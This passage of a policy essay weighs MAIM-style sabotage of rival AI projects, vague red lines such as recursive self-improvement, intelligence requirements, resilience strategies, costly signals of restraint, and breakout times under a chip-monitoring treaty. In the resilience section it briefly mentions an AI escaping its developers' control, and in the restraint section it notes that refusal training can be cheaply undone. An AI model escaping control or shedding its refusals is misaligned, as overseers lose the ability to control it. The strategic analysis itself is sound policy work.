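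Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone recognises and radar can detect in time for a response. AI improves in small steps, none of which looks like an attack. A state that tolerates each step because it is only slightly worse than the last may never find a reason to act before its rival reaches superintelligence.

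Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line. They think disruption would clearly be justified if huge numbers of AI systems were designing the next generation with no human help. This wisely excludes people who merely use AI to help with research, since otherwise every leading AI company would be a target. But researchers can hand over their work gradually, and from outside, a data centre full of AI researchers might look much like one full of AI systems answering customers. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate the company's progress, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

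The researcher David Abecassis raised a second problem, that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. Suppose a government needs two months to confirm that a recursion has begun, one month to decide, and one to carry out sabotage it has already planned. It can wait for the recursion to begin if the recursion will take a year. If the recursion will take three weeks, the government has to act on an earlier sign, when it has less evidence of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, which is true if the rival has let the inspectors in.

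They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can deter, but the start of a recursion may not be as obvious as a failed power grid.

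The same nuclear threat is also a problem for MAIM, which depends on states being willing to sabotage rival AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite the threat as a reason for China not to attack an American AI project with cyberweapons, because China couldn't be sure that the American response would stop short of nuclear war.

### Hiding, hardening and copying a project

A state that fears sabotage can try to make it harder. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it could spread the work over many sites, conceal data centres or build them underground, and move training elsewhere after an attack. It could also threaten massive retaliation. They call this a risky strategy, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements between the two sides.

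Today's projects are mostly too large and too poorly guarded to hide this way, so Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument for now. If a state later fortified its project and refused to negotiate while its rivals stepped up their interference, they think it would have confirmed its belligerent intentions. That inference is too quick, because a state that has just been sabotaged has an obvious defensive reason to fortify, and one whose models might be stolen should protect them anyway. Fortification helps distinguish aggression from fear only if the rival has offered the state some other way to be safe.

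An AI model is a file, so destroying one data centre may leave copies elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could also keep a lead from becoming decisive, because China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. One defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But if the danger is that nobody can control the AI, theft spreads that danger to a second state.

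### Would the threat deter or provoke?

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not stop the project. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it. Suppose the project costs 10 units and sole control of superintelligence would be worth 100. If the only penalty is losing the project, the state should go ahead unless sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed.

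Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to continue, because interference would force it to spend money on protection, slow it down and push it towards less dangerous methods. These are real benefits, but they amount to delay more than deterrence, and the saboteur would have to keep interfering.

The decision rule from earlier shows how a government might choose between steps on the ladder. Suppose its leaders consider domination by a rival and a nuclear war equally bad. They think either a cyberattack or a missile strike would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project (*e* = 0.5), and that if they waited they would have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it later (*q* = 0.1). Leaving aside financial cost, acting is better when 0.4*p* is greater than *d*, where *p* is the chance that the project would bring disaster and *d* is the chance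 that acting would lead to nuclear war. A cyberattack with a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war is therefore worthwhile if *p* exceeds 1.25 per cent, while a missile strike with a 5 per cent chance is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 12.5 per cent.

A government could therefore have good reason to hack a project that it would be foolish to bomb. But each side would have to guess these numbers and how the other would respond. Both thresholds would be higher if leaders thought domination less terrible than nuclear war, as Wildeford and Delaney suspect China's leaders might.

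Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even without a written doctrine. Agreed steps, in their view, might at least make an attack less chaotic. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is less hopeful and describes MAIM as a hyperactive version of nuclear deterrence with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

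A doctrine can also change what governments consider normal. Building data centres is currently legitimate and bombing them is not, and MAIM requires that to change. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through AI can count as an act of war, much as Bostrom treated unregulated assemblers as aggression in 2002. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting the strategy, complained that it repeatedly described a desired outcome as inevitable, as if to make it come true. This matters because a government that believes sabotage is inevitable has more reason to strike first.

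### What intelligence agencies would need to know

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, is imminent or already exists. It takes no position on whether AGI will arrive, although TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* described the report as treating AGI as inevitable.

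Stokes considers what each government might do while both are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. He warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. He also doubts MAIM's first assumption. He does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, because a state would still have to put it to work at a reasonable cost. He finds China less committed to AGI than Silicon Valley is, though AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

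The report recommends tracking the resources going into AGI and running an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls bombing data centres the most dangerous option. His other recommendations are much milder and include talks with China and programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

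At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* relays the account from the South China Morning Post. Starting early makes sense even for someone who opposes any attack, because officials will find it harder to lower their standard of evidence in a panic if they have already set it in calm times.

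*Military strikes on China's data centers*, in the state-run Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism, and expressed concern that ideas from CNAS could become official policy. TechRadar asked whether China could justify bombing American data centres for the same reason. If a lead in AI justifies a strike, it seems that China could, since American companies are ahead.

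Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, describes an "analytical vacuum" in American and allied policy on Chinese AI. At least seven Chinese developers produce capable systems, and many of their models are free to download. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of such models, each weeks or months after release. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of every release, a classified testing programme and a public report on China's AI industry twice a year. He would measure what Chinese models can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better.

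These assessments concern products that anybody can test. With a secret project, analysts would have to work from construction sites, electricity use, chip purchases and perhaps a few researchers who had stopped publishing, all of which would also fit a large commercial company. Satellites could show that China had built a huge data centre, but analysts would need a spy or a stolen file to learn how good the AI inside was. Even if they obtained the model, they might disagree about whether it would give China a lasting advantage. Stokes' standard of evidence would have to cover that judgement too, and spying on China could not provide all of the evidence needed.

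### How advice changed with the time available

RAND has tested how people advise a president in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants played senior officials in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Adviser and recommended a course of action to the president.

Participants first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true.

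Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI threatening humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China, while those who worried more about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work.

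Six discussions of an invented crisis can't predict what a president would do. But all the participants had the same reports, and much of their disagreement came from beliefs that the reports could neither confirm nor rule out. It is also worrying that someone who thinks there are only weeks left will want to skip the checks that might show there are years, as happened on a smaller scale when American troops nearly boarded the Chinese ship. A government could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which checks it will never skip.

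### Surviving a rival's lead

A state that could live with its rival's success would have much less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

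They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers put nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find. A government whose submarines would survive a first strike did not have to launch at the first alarm, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Similarly, if the United States knew that its nuclear forces, power grid and communications would keep working even if a rival with better AI attacked them, it could take longer to decide whether the rival was dangerous.

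In the decision rule, this resilience reduces the loss from missing the threat and raises *q*, the chance of dealing with it later. Sabotage then brings less benefit, but its risk of starting a war stays the same. Like stockpiling respirators, the strategy doesn't depend on identifying an enemy's intentions. It would also help whether the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself, both of which are considered in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

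Planners would be defending against weapons that superhuman scientists have not yet invented. They can protect against some likely ones, such as better cyberattacks, but if superintelligence could overcome any defence, the strategy would fail in the case that matters most. It also offers limited protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control. Backup power and secure communications would help a country cope with such an AI, but deterrence relies on an opponent who fears retaliation.

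The strategy also conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not harden their AI projects in ways that look threatening. If the United States protected its data centres so that it could survive an attack, China would lose some of its ability to stop an American bid for dominance. Protecting hospitals, power stations and nuclear command systems first would give most of the benefit and alarm China less. Each side would also need its own protection, because American resilience does not reassure China.

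### Promising not to use an advantage

The leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it will not destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this if powerful AI gave it overwhelming superiority. They are not sure AI could give any country that much power, but rivals might fear that outcome enough to attack. The United States has a strong interest in avoiding such a war, even if it would win.

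A promise made now becomes less credible as power shifts. The United States cares about its reputation partly because it needs other countries to trade with it and support it, and a state strong enough to dominate them all would need them less. Its leaders may also change, so even Chinese officials who trusted the current president completely would have to worry about the next one. Or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination looks easy.

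International relations scholars study costly signals, which are actions expensive enough to make a promise more believable. Patell and Guest find that most of them work badly here:

| Signal | What the state does | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Makes a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may no longer care about embarrassment |
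| Unrecoverable costs | Spends money now, or in instalments, whatever happens later | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack before it was ready |
| Reducible costs | Hands over assets and gets them back if it keeps its word | The assets would have to be worth more than domination |

Suppose an aggressive government has promised not to seek domination but would gain 1,000 units from it. The prospect of losing 50 units of reputation would not stop it. Spending 50 units now would not stop it either, because they would be gone whether or not it kept the promise. A deposit of 50 units, forfeited if it broke the promise, would give it something to lose. But the deposit would have to exceed 1,000 units to change its decision, and there is no obvious way for anyone to hold that much.

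A stronger approach would be for the United States to make domination impossible by building AI that lacked the necessary abilities or refused to use them, even when its own government asked. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the model file can cheaply undo much of the training that makes them refuse. An AI without obviously military abilities might still help to invent weapons or build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also warn that methods for making such limits permanent could lock in bad principles or prevent developers from correcting mistakes.

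They think rivals' uncertainty makes restraint more practical. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give decisive superiority, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. Multiplied, these give a 15 per cent chance of disaster, above the 12.5 per cent threshold for a missile strike in the earlier example. If American measures cut the chance of such use to 30 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 9 per cent and the strike no longer makes sense. But 9 per cent is still far above the 1.25 per cent threshold for a cyberattack, so restraint might prevent a war but not sabotage.

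The measures may also be needed only until China catches up. Patell and Guest suggest combining several, such as regular diplomacy, instructions in AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and legal limits on how American officials may use AI. Washington would have to include private companies, because rivals may not distinguish them from the state. For example, Chinese military researchers saw a demonstration of American power when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat human champions at Go.

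Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. This is a good answer for measures that sacrifice little military strength, but it is less persuasive for a guarantee that would also stop American AI from doing useful scientific work.

### Verified limits and the time needed to break them

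States could also agree not to build a dangerous system and let inspectors check. A RAND model suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until states can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the global risks. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue is a start, but inspections would require far more of both governments.

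Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model and require owners to keep all but very small clusters of advanced chips in monitored facilities. Monitoring chips is sensible because few companies can make the best ones and training needs many of them.

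Patell and Guest, discussing American guarantees, explain that inspectors would have to establish both that the AI systems they can see are within the limits and that there are no others. The second is harder, since it may mean tracking large numbers of chips across a whole country. Governments would also want to keep inspectors from learning how their best models work. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that confirms where chips are, and AI that helps inspect data centres without people seeing everything.

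No inspection system would be perfect, so the treaty has to leave enough time to respond to a violation. Nuclear negotiators call the time a violator needs the breakout time. They designed the 2015 agreement to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for one bomb. For AI, the simplest estimate is

*T* = *F* / (*N* × *r*),

where *F* is the number of calculations needed to train the dangerous system, *N* the number of chips the violator has, and *r* the number of useful calculations each chip does per second.

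Nobody knows *F*. Suppose it is 10²⁷ today and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip achieves in practice. Suppose also that better methods reduce *F* by two thirds every year:

| Chips available to the violator | Breakout time today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 3.2 months | 32 days |
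| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

Suppose the other parties needed six months in all: three to find a hidden site, one to confirm its purpose, and two to agree on a response and carry it out. They could respond in time to 100,000 hidden chips today but not a year from now. With 10,000 hidden chips, they would still have enough time two years from now. A treaty that never changed would slowly stop working, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, or governments would have to restrict research into better AI methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

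A violator might also expel the inspectors and use the chips it had declared. This would be the clear danger signal that the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for in 1946, and other states would not have to spend time searching. But with a million declared chips, the violator might need only a month to finish training. Dividing the chips among several countries, or fitting them with locks that need regular permission from more than one government, would leave it with fewer to seize. The table also assumes that training starts from scratch, so a state that had kept a copy of an existing advanced model could finish sooner.

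States that agreed to halt AI development would still need a way to stop violators. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect violations and forcibly prevent them, and they see MAIM as a path to such an agreement. Sabotage to enforce a treaty would carry many of the same risks of war as sabotage without one. But the saboteurs would have better evidence, because a state that hid 100,000 chips after agreeing to declare them would struggle to claim they were for ordinary business.
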